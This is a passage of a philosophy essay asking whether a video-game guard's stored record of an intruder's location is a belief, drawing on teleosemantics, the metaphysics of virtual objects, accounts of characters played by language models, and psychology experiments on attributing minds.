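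## What the states would be about, and whose they would be

The guard's record is supposed to be about "the intruder", but that name could refer to several things. Suppose a player called Nadia is moving a jewel thief through the warehouse. "The intruder" could be Nadia, the figure on her screen, the thief in the game's story, or the thief's entry in the game state, which consists of voltages on a chip. "The guard" is ambiguous too. It can mean the night watchman in the story or the part of the program that stores the numbers.

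### Five things the record could be about

| What the record is about | What (12, 7) would mean |
|---|---|
| The human player | Nadia has her character on tile (12, 7) |
| The fictional thief | The thief is behind the crates |
| The virtual body | The figure is on tile (12, 7) |
| The entry in the game state | The entry's two numbers are 12 and 7 |
| A pattern in memory | Certain transistors have certain voltages |

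At second 0 all five candidate contents are correct, though the thief is behind the crates only in the story. By second 10 all five are wrong, if the record is about the present. So we can't tell which one is the record's content by checking when the guard makes a mistake.

Tracking theorists have some reason to deny that the guard's record is about Nadia. If she passes the controller to her brother at second 3, the guard keeps going after the same figure. If the game lets her switch to playing a second thief, the guard still goes to the crates. The record does carry information about her, since it holds (12, 7) only because of the buttons she pressed, but the guard doesn't need that information to catch the figure. The record would more plausibly be about her if the guard's task were to entertain whoever is playing.

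A tracking theorist has less reason to say the record is about the jewel thief, because he doesn't exist and so can't trigger a sight test. The game's writers could turn him into a spy without changing any number in the program. The record might still be about him, since people can think about things that don't exist, but tracking wouldn't explain how.

A particular pattern of voltages isn't a good candidate either, because the computer may move the entry to another part of its memory during the chase without affecting the guard.

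That leaves the virtual body and the entry in the game state, and the theory doesn't determine which of the two the record would be about. The virtual body is always wherever the entry puts it, whereas the little black things in Shea's frog example can be something other than flies. So a programmer can't make the record match the body more often without also making it match the entry more often, or the reverse.

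The record is also indefinite about which intruder it concerns. Suppose a second thief crawls in behind the crates as the first crawls out. The guard arrives and finds someone at (12, 7). The controller stored a tile but no name, so nothing in it settles whether the record's content is that the first thief was there, which is false, or that some thief was, which is true.

### If the intruder is a real digital object

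Chalmers (2018), in *The Virtual and the Real*, argues that virtual objects are real digital objects. Fraser (2024), in *The Social Reality of Virtual Worlds*, sets out his main argument:

1. Virtual objects have certain causal powers, such as the power to affect other virtual objects and the people using the computer.
2. Digital objects really have those powers, and nothing else does.
3. So virtual objects are digital objects.

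If this is right, the virtual body and a data structure in the computer are the same thing, so we no longer have to choose between them. The record is then true at second 0 and false at second 10. Grabarczyk distinguishes a weak version of the view, that virtual objects are real simply because they are data structures, from a stronger one, and considers the weak version much less controversial. The weak version is enough to give the record something real to be about.

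Chalmers also has a reply to the objection that the record can't be about an intruder because no real burglar ever came near the guard. It draws on Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its lakes contain a liquid chemically different from water. When people there say "water", they mean that liquid. Chalmers thinks the same holds for a simulated Earth, so someone who had always lived there would use "tree" for digital trees. Similarly, the guard has only ever dealt with digital intruders, so its record would be about one of those and wouldn't be a failed attempt to represent a human burglar. This reply helps only if the record already has content, because it explains what the content is about, not why the record has any.

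Fraser counters that digital objects don't correspond neatly to the things players recognise. When Mario touches a mushroom, he grows. Fraser supposes that the program does this by replacing one data structure with another for a taller Mario. Players say it's the same Mario because that is the story. If the story were that Mario's taller twin had replaced him, they would count two Marios, even though the program would be doing exactly the same thing.

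Suppose a guard stores the identification number of the thief's entry in the program, not just a tile. When the thief changes into a stolen uniform, the program deletes that entry and creates a new one. The guard is now looking for something that no longer exists, although in the story the thief is still in the building. Whether the guard's record is about the thief or the deleted entry depends on whether we go by the story or by the program.

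In a related objection, Juul (2021) points out in *The Game of Video Game Objects* that pictures and painted skies in a game have data structures too, yet players don't treat them as objects. He thinks players decide what counts as a rock or a door by what they are trying to do. For example, a door that won't open is still a door to someone who wants to keep attackers out.

A guard might classify things differently from the players. In the software Juul used to build his game, a designer can untick one box to make a rock invisible, though characters still bump into it, and untick another to let characters walk through a rock that looks solid. If the guard's stored map includes only things characters bump into, the guard will go round the first rock and straight through the second. Its map would be about obstacles, and we would be the ones classifying them as rocks.

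Fraser thinks that virtual objects consist of data structures, but that people help to determine which data structures make up which objects. He compares them to a pound coin. Its metal and its origin at the Royal Mint make it a pound, but only because of laws and customs. It would still be a pound if it fell behind a sofa and everyone forgot it. On this view, the record can be true or false whatever anyone thinks about the chase. But whether the thief in uniform is the thief the guard saw depends partly on how designers and players understand the game. People would therefore supply that part of the record's content, even if the rest came from tracking.

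### If the intruder is a fiction

McDonnell and Wildman (2020) think virtual objects are fictional. They follow Kendall Walton, who compares works of fiction to the props in children's games. A doll prompts a child to imagine a baby, and the images and sounds of a video game prompt a player to imagine a thief in a warehouse. Juul (2019), in *Virtual Reality*, also argues that virtual objects have a fictional element, because games always copy only some features of the things they depict.

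A fictionalist can say that the record is true at second 0 in the sense that, in the fiction, the thief is behind the crates. But the record is a real pair of numbers, and it would be odd for them to be about someone who exists only in a story. It seems more natural to say that the watchman in the story has a belief about the thief, and that this belief is true or false in the story. The belief then has an object, but this account no longer attributes any mental state to the program.

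Fraser raises another problem by imagining a player who turns off the monitor and speakers but keeps pressing buttons. She holds down the button for walking forward and assumes her character is still walking, when he has actually dropped through a trapdoor and died. Fraser thinks there are definite facts about what happened to him, but if the fiction depends on images and sounds, it's hard to see what would determine them. If Nadia's screen goes dark at second 1, the program still moves the thief to the window and the guard still searches the crates. Chalmers can say that the guard is mistaken, whereas a fictionalist may have to say that nothing makes the guard's record false until the picture comes back. Fraser admits he has no argument to persuade someone who doesn't share his intuition. Still, it seems strange for the guard's error to depend on whether Nadia's monitor is on.

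The philosopher Velleman accepts that the bodies in virtual worlds are fictional, but he thinks these worlds differ from make-believe. If one child playing pirates pretends to stab another, there is no fact about whether the wound is fatal until one of them says so or pretends to die. Even a video of the game wouldn't settle it. In a virtual world, there are usually many facts that no player knows, and a player has to send her character to look round a corner to find out what is there. Nadia may have no idea which tile her thief is on, but the thief is still on a particular tile, and the guard's record may or may not match it. If a child were playing the guard in a game of make-believe, the children might have to negotiate whether he was looking in the right place.

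Nadia might shout "He's looking for me!" as the guard approaches. Robson and Meskin, in *Videogames as Self-involving Interactive Fictions*, take such remarks seriously. They accept that some games, such as *Tetris*, aren't fictions in any ordinary sense, but they think most are. In these games, they think, a player's actions make things true of her in the fiction. If Nadia's character hides behind the crates, it's true in the fiction that Nadia is hiding there. This is true only in her own playthrough, because the game's makers didn't create a fiction about her. A friend watching her play would have to say "He's looking for you" instead.

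So the guard's belief could be about Nadia after all, at least within the fiction. But if she hands the gamepad to her brother during the chase, then in the fiction the guard is presumably now looking for him. The object of the guard's belief would have changed from one person to another without any change in the guard's controller or its record.

### The watchman and the controller

When Nadia moves the thief, she acts on her own wish to escape and doesn't have to invent one for him. Velleman thinks this is normal in virtual worlds, where players act on their own curiosity and desires. He thinks a player who points to her character and says "That's me" means that it is her fictional body. He compares her to a passenger on a crowded train who says "Sorry, that's me" when someone complains about an elbow in the ribs.

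Nobody is behind the guard in this way, so any beliefs it has must belong either to the watchman in the story or to something in the program. The watchman's beliefs are fictional, like the thief's diamonds. The story determines what he believes, which can be very different from what the controller stores.

Suppose a designer puts an invisible trigger across the warehouse door. When the thief crosses it, the game plays a recording of the guard shouting "I saw him!", even if the guard is facing the wall. In the story, the watchman now knows about the thief, but the guard keeps patrolling because the sight test has found nothing and the controller has no record of the thief. Conversely, the thief might have bribed the watchman in the story, who knows the thief has left and is only pretending to search, while the controller stores (12, 7) and runs its usual search.

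The two can also differ in number. Some games could use one controller to run a whole squad. When one guard sees the thief, the controller writes (12, 7) in its only record, and all four guards turn towards the crates. Players will probably assume that the first guard radioed the others, so the story has four men with four beliefs, but the program has only one record. If a programmer deleted it, all four guards would go back on patrol. If we count believers by their states, there is at most one here, with four bodies. The case for four would be stronger if the controller kept a separate record for each guard, because two guards could then disagree about where the thief was.

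Saving and reloading a game again separates the watchman in the story from the guard in the program. Nadia saves her game at second 5, gets caught, and reloads it the next day. In the story, the watchman keeps crossing the floor, but in the program the old guard is gone and the computer builds a new one from the saved file. If the file includes the record, the new guard heads for (12, 7), although it has never run a sight test. Its record can still carry information about the original sighting, because the numbers came from there. If the file leaves the record out, the guard returns to its patrol. Nadia could also load the file on two computers at once and get two guards with equal claims to be the one she saved.

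So the watchman is the wrong choice for anyone who wants to credit a real thing with a belief. As with the replies to Searle, the controller's links to the rest of the game matter too, so a better choice is the whole running character, which consists of the controller, the senses that supply it and the body it moves.

### Characters played by language models

Philosophers are having a similar argument about characters that language models play, such as a chatbot's helpful assistant or an invented companion. Jonathan Birch thinks it's an illusion that someone is there throughout the conversation. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) reports his argument that each reply is a separate event, and that ten replies might come from ten copies of a model in ten data centres. Only the text of the conversation so far connects them.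 Birch thinks this is too little for the kind of psychological continuity that makes someone the same person over time.

He compares this to one doctor taking over from another. Keeling and Street agree that clinical notes alone don't make the second doctor psychologically continuous with the first. But they think there would be continuity if the second were an exact functional duplicate of the first, with the same memories and dispositions, and two copies of one model are duplicates of this sort.

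They also think Birch is wrong about where to look for the character. In their view, it emerges in the conversation, as the user and the model each predict what the other will do, and isn't inside any model. In William Goldman's novel *The Princess Bride*, several men take on the role of the Dread Pirate Roberts in turn. Similarly, different models could keep one character going, as long as its later states depend on its earlier ones in the right way. For example, if a user tells the character off for being condescending, it might apologise more readily for the rest of the conversation.

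A character might still be only a role that something else is playing. Keeling and Street imagine Roberta and Callum playing *Dungeons & Dragons*, with Roberta as a ruthless queen and Callum as a bard. Callum can predict what the queen will do from the queen's wishes, as if the two characters had minds of their own. He can predict it just as well from what Roberta wants and how she thinks the queen should behave. The second explanation needs only two minds instead of four, and it still works when the players stop to argue about the rules.

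They deny that the model stands behind its character as Roberta stands behind the queen. Several models may contribute to one character, and outside conversations a model often produces text that makes no sense as the behaviour of an agent. They also deny that the user has made the character up, as Chuck does in the film *Cast Away* when he befriends a volleyball called Wilson. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island, we would have no reason to expect the two to agree on what Wilson was going to do, because Wilson does nothing to correct either of them. Two users who guess wrongly about a chatbot's character, by contrast, can both learn from its reply.

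Keeling and Street conclude that simple video game characters plausibly have beliefs and desires if Dennett is right that minds are a matter of real patterns in behaviour. They don't try to show that he is right or claim that the characters are conscious.

Their account of continuity applies easily to the guard. The controller runs again at every step of the chase, and the record connects each step to the next. For example, the confidence is 0.75 at second 5 because it was 0.80 at second 4. If a saved file preserves the record, the reloaded guard continues the same series and could be the same believer, if it is a believer at all. If the file leaves out the record, the guard is more like a chatbot after a "jailbreak", a prompt that suddenly changes its personality. Keeling and Street think a new character may have replaced the old one in such cases. Birch's argument has less force against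 an ordinary guard, because one program on one computer usually handles the whole chase.

The guard also differs from Wilson. Two players who had never met would both learn, by watching it, that it searches the last place it saw someone, and nobody like Roberta is acting the part while it walks. The scripted line "I saw him!" is different, because it is best explained by a writer wanting the guard to say it at the door. The preference for fewer minds would also count against treating a squad that shares one record as four believers.

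But the guard does badly on the condition that matters most to Keeling and Street, which is that talk of a character's mental states must predict its behavior better than simpler explanations do. They doubt that a model meets this condition when it talks like a pirate after being told only "You are a pirate", since the instruction and the way the model works already explain the pirate talk. The guard's few lines of code explain its search at least as well. The guard also does nothing like the mutual prediction that they think sustains a character in conversation. Nadia tries to predict what the guard will do next, but the guard stores only where it saw her thief and nothing about what she might be planning.

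## Whether the case refutes any theory of content

Someone who is sure that the guard has no thoughts could use it as a counterexample to a theory on which its record has content:

1. According to the theory, any state that meets certain conditions is about something in the way that our thoughts are.
2. The guard's record meets those conditions.
3. The guard's record is not about anything in the way that our thoughts are.
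4. So the theory is false.

Philosophers usually make this argument about simple organisms, and the game character version extends it. Artiga, in *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, discusses bacteria whose tiny internal magnetic structures line them up with the Earth's magnetic field, which helps them move down to water with little oxygen. The standard form of teleosemantics implies that many simple detectors like this are representations, and Artiga reports that some philosophers reject the theory for that reason. Schulte (2015), in *Perceptual representations*, attributes a powerful version of the objection to Tyler Burge, who claims that all teleosemantic theories apply too broadly.

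In her reply to Piccinini, Mendelovici claims that misrepresentation can occur without the aboutness of thoughts. This suggests a related argument, that the guard could be wrong about where the intruder is without having a thought about him. But the argument refutes only a theory on which the possibility of error is sufficient for aboutness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* treats that possibility as a general requirement, not a guarantee.

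The guard is in one way a weaker counterexample to teleosemantics than the bacterium, because a teleosemanticist can say that the guard's functions come from its designers' intentions, while nobody designed the bacterium. But if a theory counts design as a source of functions, the guard is the better counterexample to it, because we know exactly how the guard works.

### Adding a condition that the guard fails

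A defender of the theory could answer the argument by denying that the record meets the theory's conditions. *Kolors Without Colors, Representation Without Intentionality* (Mendelovici and Bourget 2020) sets out Karen Neander's theory of perceptual content, which is precise enough to test. The theory's simplest rule is that if a system has the function of responding to C by producing R, then R represents C. At second 0, the guard's sight system responds to the intruder's being at (12, 7) by writing the record. If that is the system's function, the record represents his being there. When several causes are candidates for what R represents, another rule picks the most distant one, so the record would represent the intruder's position and not the result of the sight test.

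Neander holds that a thing's function is whatever it was selected for doing. She could therefore deny that the guard has mental states with content, provided that copying code from one game to the next isn't the right kind of selection.

Requiring a history of selection has a drawback, though. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, considers the first creature in evolution to come close to having a representation. Suppose that a mutation gives her an inner state that responds to snakes and makes her flee. She survives and passes the mutation on. She and her young behave in the same way when they meet a snake, but only the young have a state with a history of selection, so on this view only they represent the snake. Peters finds this unattractive and points out that, unlike the swampman, such a creature must really have existed.

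The same thing could happen in a series of games. A studio writes a search routine for one game and copies it unchanged into the sequel because it worked well. If code gets its functions only from selection, the guard in the sequel may represent the intruder while the guard in the first game does not.

Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, looks for a compromise. He allows a chance double of a person to have states with content, but says that content must depend on structures whose reason for persisting gives them a function. This could make the guard harder to exclude, since a studio may keep a search routine through several updates because of what it does.

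Other conditions concern the senses. Burge requires perceptual constancy, as when a woman watches a friend walk away and keeps seeing him as the same size, although his image on her retina shrinks. The guard has nothing like this, because its sight test starts from the intruder's true position. But a programmer could give it a picture of the scene, as Duncan the terrier has, and a routine that works out distance from the height of the intruder's image. If the image is 90 pixels tall at ten metres, it will be 45 pixels tall at twenty, so the routine can divide 900 by the height in pixels to get the distance in metres. The routine can also be wrong, since it will put the intruder at twenty metres if he crouches to half his height at ten.

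Dretske's requirement of learning also excludes the basic guard. Again, a programmer could add a count of the intruders the guard has found in each place, and have it search the place with the highest count first.

Each of these changes might take a few dozen lines of code. Anyone who was sure that the original guard had no thoughts will probably be just as sure about the new one. If that reaction refuted the original theory, it also refutes the improved one. A theorist can resist this conclusion only if she has a reason for the new condition other than excluding the guard. Dretske has one, since he introduced learning to explain how a brain's signals could be wrong.

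### Accepting that the guard has a very small mind

A theorist could instead accept that the record is about the intruder in the way our thoughts are about things, only much more simply. Tomasik's view that game characters differ from animals only in degree makes this easier to believe, although his main concern is how much the characters matter morally.

Artiga defends a similar view about crickets. Some crickets have a nerve cell called AN2 that fires when they hear the ultrasound of a hunting bat, and its firing makes them steer away. Most philosophers who have discussed such detectors deny that they represent anything. Millikan accepts that they do, but only as a limiting case, "in the way zero is a number". But zero is as much a number as seven is, and Artiga thinks that detectors are representations in the full sense. He argues that their content helps to explain behaviour, that attributing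 content to them usefully guides research, and that they can be wrong.

He supports the claim about explanation with a distinction from Dretske. The cell is firing now because of tonight's bat. Its firing makes the cricket turn because the cell has usually fired when bats were around, and evolution connected it to the cricket's steering for that reason. We can explain the guard in the same way. It walks to (12, 7) now because it saw the intruder there, and the record controls its legs because a programmer knew that the record would usually match the intruder's position.

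Dretske thinks that content explains behaviour only when the animal has learned the connection. He compares natural selection to a man called Clyde who prefers redheads. Clyde's preference explains why he is with Doris, but not why Doris has red hair. Artiga replies that philosophers have largely abandoned the idea behind this comparison. The comparison also fits the guard badly, because a programmer, unlike Clyde, produces the feature she wants. But if the explanation depends on what she knew, the record's content looks derived.

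Artiga concludes only that detectors represent things. To infer that the guard has a small mind, someone would need a further premise, such as the thesis Hegarty discusses that a state is mental if and only if it has underived content, and would also have to show that the record's content is underived.

If she succeeds, many other things may have minds too. A lift stores the number of the floor where someone pressed the button. If that person takes the stairs instead, the lift still goes to the floor and opens its doors. This closely resembles the guard's walk to the crates, but hardly anyone would say that the lift thinks someone is there. A functionalist could exclude the lift by requiring a stored record to serve several goals, as a bee's does, but this would also exclude the basic guard.

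### Limiting the theory to representation

The remaining option is to deny that the theory was meant to explain how thoughts are about things. Neander introduces her topic with everyday examples, such as tasting coffee, remembering a white sandy beach or imagining a walk on Mars. Mendelovici and Bourget think that her theory doesn't explain these, but may well explain the representations that cognitive scientists find in brains. If so, the guard is no longer a counterexample, because its record could be a representation of that kind without being like a thought.

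This would also make the vagueness of the guard's record less of a problem. Mendelovici and Bourget suggest that the scientists' kind of representation may have somewhat indefinite content. A theorist who agreed would not have to decide whether the record means that the intruder is at (12, 7) or that the guard last saw him there.

How much a theorist would have to give up depends on what the theory was meant to do. Shea's theory already leaves beliefs aside, so he would give up nothing. Neander wanted to solve part of Brentano's problem, so she would have to give up her main aim.

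Papineau's description of the theory in *Teleosemantics* suggests a less demanding version of this reply. He treats it as a theory of representations in general, including both beliefs and public things such as maps and sentences. All of these are true under some conditions and false under others. Someone who says or thinks that Elvis Presley once visited Paris is right if and only if he did. A teleosemanticist could therefore explain what makes both a thought and the guard's record true or false, and leave another theory to explain why only the first is a thought. But someone who holds that underived content makes a state mental can say this only if the record's content is derived.

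The table shows the replies that seem most natural for some of the main theories.

| Theorist | Reply to the argument | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske | The guard fails a condition, because it never learns | A simple character that does learn may pass |
| Neander | The guard fails a condition, if selection hasn't given its code a function | Two guards with the same code may differ in content |
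| Shea | The theory covers representation and not belief | Little or nothing |
| Carruthers | The basic guard fails, but a soldier in *F.E.A.R.* may have a simple mind | Some game characters have beliefs |
| Dennett | The guard has a very simple belief | Thermostats have beliefs too |

Searle and the supporters of phenomenal intentionality don't need to answer the argument, because they agree that the record lacks the aboutness of thoughts. The argument is strongest against a theory that is supposed to explain thought and whose conditions the guard clearly meets. Of the theories in the table, Dennett's fits that description best, but he already accepts that thermostats have beliefs, so he is unlikely to give up his theory because it implies that the guard has them too.

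### Whether the reaction to the guard is evidence

To many people it seems obvious that the guard has no thoughts, but nobody discovered this by examining its program. Philosophers disagree about how much such a reaction should count.

Teleosemanticists have already had this dispute over the swampman, who seems to have thoughts although their theory implies that he doesn't. Peters reports that many of them dismiss the case because it is imaginary. Papineau says that imaginary swampmen matter no more to the theory than imaginary molecules matter to chemistry, but he admits that real swampmen would be evidence against it. A theorist might explain away a few real ones, as a chemist might explain away rare molecules of heavy water, but not a large number.

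Theorists can't dismiss the guard in this way, because real games contain guards that work much as this invented one does. However, Papineau is concerned with what people ordinarily say about actual cases, and players ordinarily say that guards think things. They may take it back when challenged, but ordinary usage doesn't clearly support the claim that the guard has no thoughts.

Mendelovici and Bourget look for evidence about content that doesn't depend on any theory of content. One source is introspection, by which we can know, for example, that we are thinking about a beach rather than the inside of a volcano. The other is the role a state plays in someone's psychology. A woman who sees a red tomato will probably come to believe there is a tomato in front of her, notice that she is seeing it, and reach for it if she is hungry.

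We can't learn anything about the guard through introspection. The guard's record leads to suitable behaviour, but not to further beliefs or to a thought about what the guard is doing. This limitation is a better reason to deny that the guard has thoughts than the feeling that it has none. A functionalist could still reply that the limitation only shows how small the guard's mind is.

The Real Problem that Woodward describes would also support the claim. But anyone who thinks that causal relations alone can't produce aboutness already has an argument against tracking theories, and the example of the guard doesn't strengthen it.

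Something irrelevant may also be causing the reaction. A writer in The Philosophers' Magazine compares a cat that becomes active when you walk into a room with a game character that does the same. The cat was doing something before you arrived, and its response depends on who you are and what you are doing, whereas the character typically responds in exactly the same way each time. If this is why the guard seems mindless, a designer could change people's minds by adding twenty different animations and a random number generator, without changing the guard's record.

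### Experiments on seeing minds

People can see minds in things even simpler than the guard. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle, and asked them to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living creatures, usually people, though presumably none of the students thought a triangle really wanted anything.

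*Re-imaging the intentional stance* (Abu-Akel, Apperly and colleagues, 2020) used brain imaging to test how people respond to an opponent when it is described to them in different ways. Earlier studies had compared a human opponent with a computer that followed simple rules, so any difference in brain response could have been because the opponent was human or because it seemed to be thinking. The new study separated these two possibilities.

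Twenty-four students at the University of Birmingham played 50 rounds of rock, paper, scissors in a scanner against each of four opponents. The researchers described these as a professional player, a person following a script, a program that could analyse the student's strategy, and a program following a script. In fact, the students always played against a program that chose its moves at random. None of the students expressed doubt about who the opponents were.

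When the students thought their opponent was choosing freely, several brain areas associated with thinking about other minds were more active, whether the students believed the opponent was a human or a computer. Mostly the same areas were more active when the students read stories about false beliefs than when they read stories about things like out-of-date photographs. Believing the opponent was human made a difference in only two of the areas. The researchers suggest that people think about a human opponent's mind by default, even when he is following a script and his thoughts can't affect the game.

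Abu-Akel and colleagues take the results to fit Dennett's view that we can treat people and machines alike as rational agents. The moves were random in every condition, which matters more for the argument about the guard. The students' brains therefore responded differently because of what they believed about their opponents, not because of how the opponents chose their moves. The experiment doesn't show that the students thought a computer literally had beliefs, since people can think about what an opponent "wants" without meaning it literally.

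It is also unclear how many experiments of this kind test Dennett's idea. Datteri (2026) argues that attributing mental states to a system is independent of attributing rationality to it. For example, a player might say that a mercenary in *Far Cry* hates bugs without expecting him to do anything sensible about it. Another might predict a chess program's moves by looking for the best one, but deny that the program has mental states. Datteri says that studies of robots tend to test only whether people attribute mental states to them, not whether people take the intentional stance. Ziemke and a co-author similarly complain that researchers confuse this stance with everyday talk about beliefs and with our ability to work out what others are thinking.

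These experiments give us some reason to distrust both a player's feeling that the guard is thinking and the feeling that it isn't. If a description can make people look for a strategy behind random moves, then describing the guard as twenty lines of code might stop them from seeing a mind, even if it has one.

People's judgments are better evidence about what they mean by "belief" than about what beliefs are. If most people who understood the guard's program still denied, after thinking it over, that the guard literally believed anything, that would be a problem for any theory on which the ordinary concept of belief applies to the guard. A theory of what beliefs are might survive, just as chemists can correct people about what counts as water. But Papineau says such corrections need a substantial justification, such as a simpler or more unified theory. Neither Heider and Simmel nor Abu-Akel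 and colleagues asked people who had read a character's code whether the character literally had beliefs.

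## What would separate thinking from internal modelling

A car's satnav stores a map, tracks the car and works out a route, but hardly anyone would say it thinks about the journey. It has an internal model, which is data about its surroundings that it updates and uses to choose what to do. Someone who says the warehouse guard only models the intruder, and doesn't think about him, should be able to say what thinking would add. Philosophers have suggested several answers besides consciousness, and a programmer could test a game for most of them.

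### Recombining ideas

Gareth Evans argued in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that a thinker must be able to recombine the parts of her thoughts, a requirement he called the generality constraint. If she can think that Ann is tall and that Bob is angry, she can also think that Ann is angry and that Bob is tall. His reason was that thinking Ann is tall draws on two abilities, one for thinking about Ann and one for thinking of things as tall. If someone could never use either ability without the other, she would seem to have a single reaction to tall Ann rather than two abilities.

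To test a program, we could list the things and properties it stores data about, enter each pairing of a thing with a property by hand, and see whether the program can use it. The warehouse guard stores only the intruder's position. Suppose a programmer adds a record of whether the side door is open. The guard can now store that the intruder is at (12, 7) and that the door is open, but it has nowhere to store that the door is at (12, 7).

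A spreadsheet with a row for each thing and a column for each property could easily store all 200 pairings, though, including that the crates are angry. So the program must also be able to use them. Elisabeth Camp defends a very demanding version of the constraint, on which competent thinkers should be able to grasp even "Caesar is a prime number". She says that such absurd sentences usually still have a role in inference. For example, anyone who accepted this one would have to conclude that Caesar is a number. A game character could meet her version only if it could draw conclusions from combinations that its programmer never expected.

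Other philosophers require less. *The generality of particular thought* raises objections to two arguments for a strong version and defends a weaker one, and *Varieties of the Generality Constraint* (2011) reports considerable debate about how to formulate the constraint. If a reasonable range of combinations is enough, a program with a dozen might qualify, and it is hard to say why a program with three would not. Carruthers thinks a bee can have beliefs without recombining them freely.

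### Using one fact for many purposes

A person's brain stores a lot of information that the person doesn't believe in the ordinary sense. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes experiments by Bela Julesz in which people saw two patterns of random dots, one with each eye. The patterns were identical except that Julesz had shifted a patch of dots sideways in one of them. The patch seemed to float in front of the other dots or behind them. Some part of the visual system must have measured the shift, but people could only say that the patch looked nearer or further away.

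Stich calls states like this measurement *subdoxastic*, meaning they help produce beliefs without being beliefs. He thinks they differ from beliefs because people have no conscious access to them and because they are cut off from most of a person's reasoning. Beliefs, by contrast, are "inferentially promiscuous", because almost any belief can help produce almost any other, given suitable further beliefs.

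He illustrates this with grammar. Suppose a woman's brain stores a rule of English and uses it whenever she listens to someone. She then comes to believe that if this rule is correct, the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. A linguist who believed the rule would immediately conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, but she won't, because her stored rule isn't available for that kind of reasoning.

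We can run a similar test on the guard. Suppose a programmer gives it a new piece of data, that the side door is unwatched if the intruder is behind the crates. The basic guard can't use this, because only its walking routine uses the record. The programmer could write a new routine that sends another guard to the side door, but then she would have drawn the conclusion herself. The soldiers in *F.E.A.R.* do better. If she gives one of them a new action, with its preconditions and effects, the planner can combine it with the soldier's other actions without new planning code, as long as the fixed list covers everything the action involves.

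Gilbert Harman rejected the distinction between beliefs and subdoxastic states. He held that perception involves inference all the way back to the stimulation of the retina, and that we believe whatever we use as a premise in an inference. Stich agrees that perception probably involves inference, but concludes that inference can also connect states that aren't beliefs. Stich's conclusion seems better, since Harman would still need another word for the states that people can report and reason with.

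A more troublesome objection is that human beliefs aren't perfectly connected either. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that the states people express in words and those that show only in their behaviour both meet this standard imperfectly. A man who knows that his wife is away may still lay two places for dinner. So being available for many purposes comes in degrees, and Stich doesn't say how many purposes a record must serve to be a belief.

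He does explain how the guard's record could represent something without being a belief. On his account, a state represents that the intruder is behind the crates if it resembles the belief that the intruder is there, for example in its causes or effects. He sets no minimum degree of resemblance.

### Supposing what is not so

Suppose a warehouse manager wonders what would happen if she moved the crates in front of the window. She pictures them in their new place, but she doesn't walk into them on her way out, because she knows they haven't moved. Piccinini thinks a theory of intentionality has to explain this ability as well as mistakes, since people often represent something false on purpose.

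His chapter *Nonnatural Mental Representation* gives three ingredients. The system must be able to represent its actual surroundings, simulate different surroundings without sensory input, and keep track of how the simulation differs from reality.

Guiding behaviour while the intruder is out of sight is not enough to separate thinking from internal modelling. In *Situated Neural Representations* (2022), Piccinini counts such independence from current signals as one of four features of any structural representation, along with a partial match to the target's structure, activation by signals from the target and the ability to guide behaviour towards it. The guard stores only one location for the intruder and acts on it. Duncan's map assigns some probability to many places where the sheep isn't, but each is a guess about where it actually is.

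A programmer could test for supposing by halting a character mid-calculation. She would look for two versions of the situation and something that keeps them separate. If she halts a soldier's planner just after it has simulated an attack, she finds "target is dead" in the planner's hypothetical situation, while the soldier's working memory still contains a live enemy. If the program did not keep the two separate, the soldier would stop shooting as soon as it had planned to shoot.

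So the soldier passes, at least minimally, and so do many programs that hardly anyone believes can think. *Structural representations* describes a person using an interactive digital map to consider a route she may never take. A satnav compares such routes by itself. Even the red ghost in *Pac-Man* compares the tiles it could enter next and then enters only one.

Piccinini could reply that the planner lacks his first ingredient, because he thinks a brain has to learn its representations, and a programmer gave the planner its representations. He could also point out that the manager can suppose almost anything, such as burglars coming through the roof, while the planner can only change the values on a short list. But this second reply depends on how freely the character can recombine ideas, and the planner already keeps what it is trying out separate from what it stores as actual.

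### Changing a belief for a reason

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss an argument by Grace Helton that a believer must be able to change her mind:

1. Someone has a belief only if she ought to change it when she meets strong evidence against it.
2. She ought to do something only if she is able to do it.
3. So she has a belief only if she is able to change it when she meets strong evidence against it.

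The obvious test is to give a character several kinds of evidence against its record. Suppose a guard's record places an intruder behind some crates. If the guard finds that tile empty, the controller deletes the record. But if the guard passes an open window with fresh mud on the sill, it still goes to the crates, because its code doesn't connect mud with intruders.

Duncan does better, because each empty cell he sees changes the probabilities on his whole map. The same method would work for other evidence. Suppose a guard gives a probability of 0.7 that an intruder is at the crates, and 0.1 each for the van, the stairwell and the office. The guard then hears a creak that is twice as likely if the intruder is in the stairwell as if he is anywhere else. The program doubles the stairwell's figure to 0.2, which brings the total to 1.1, so it divides every figure by 1.1. The probability for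 the crates falls to about 0.64, and the probability for the stairwell rises to about 0.18.

It is harder to say what makes this a change *for a reason*. The needle of a fuel gauge also moves when the tank empties, but nobody thinks the gauge is responding to reasons. One answer is that a person can weigh evidence and sometimes reject it. If a fault blanked out the sheep in Duncan's picture, his program would rule out every cell in view, whereas a person whose sheep suddenly vanished might suspect her eyes. But a programmer could add a check for faulty pictures, and then another to detect errors in that check.

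Functionalists would probably reject Helton's first premise anyway, because they think bees can have beliefs, and it would be strange to say that a bee *ought* to change its mind. The premise may be too strong even for people, since some delusions seem to survive any amount of evidence, and we still usually call them beliefs.

### Knowing that a belief can be false

In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson discusses a dog that the philosopher Norman Malcolm described. The dog chases a cat towards an oak tree. At the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a nearby maple, but the dog doesn't see this and barks up the oak. Malcolm said we would naturally say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. The case is much like the guard's walk to the crates.

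Davidson denies that the dog thinks anything. He argues that a creature can have beliefs only if it has the idea of a belief, and he uses surprise as an example. Suppose he believes he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. To be surprised, he must recognize that his earlier belief was false, which requires a belief about that belief. Davidson thinks that creatures get the idea of a belief only by talking to one another.

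We can look for something similar in a program by checking whether it ever records that one of its records was wrong. The guard's controller doesn't do this; it just deletes the record. Duncan's measure of surprise only changes his facial expression, and nothing in his program treats the earlier map as a mistake.

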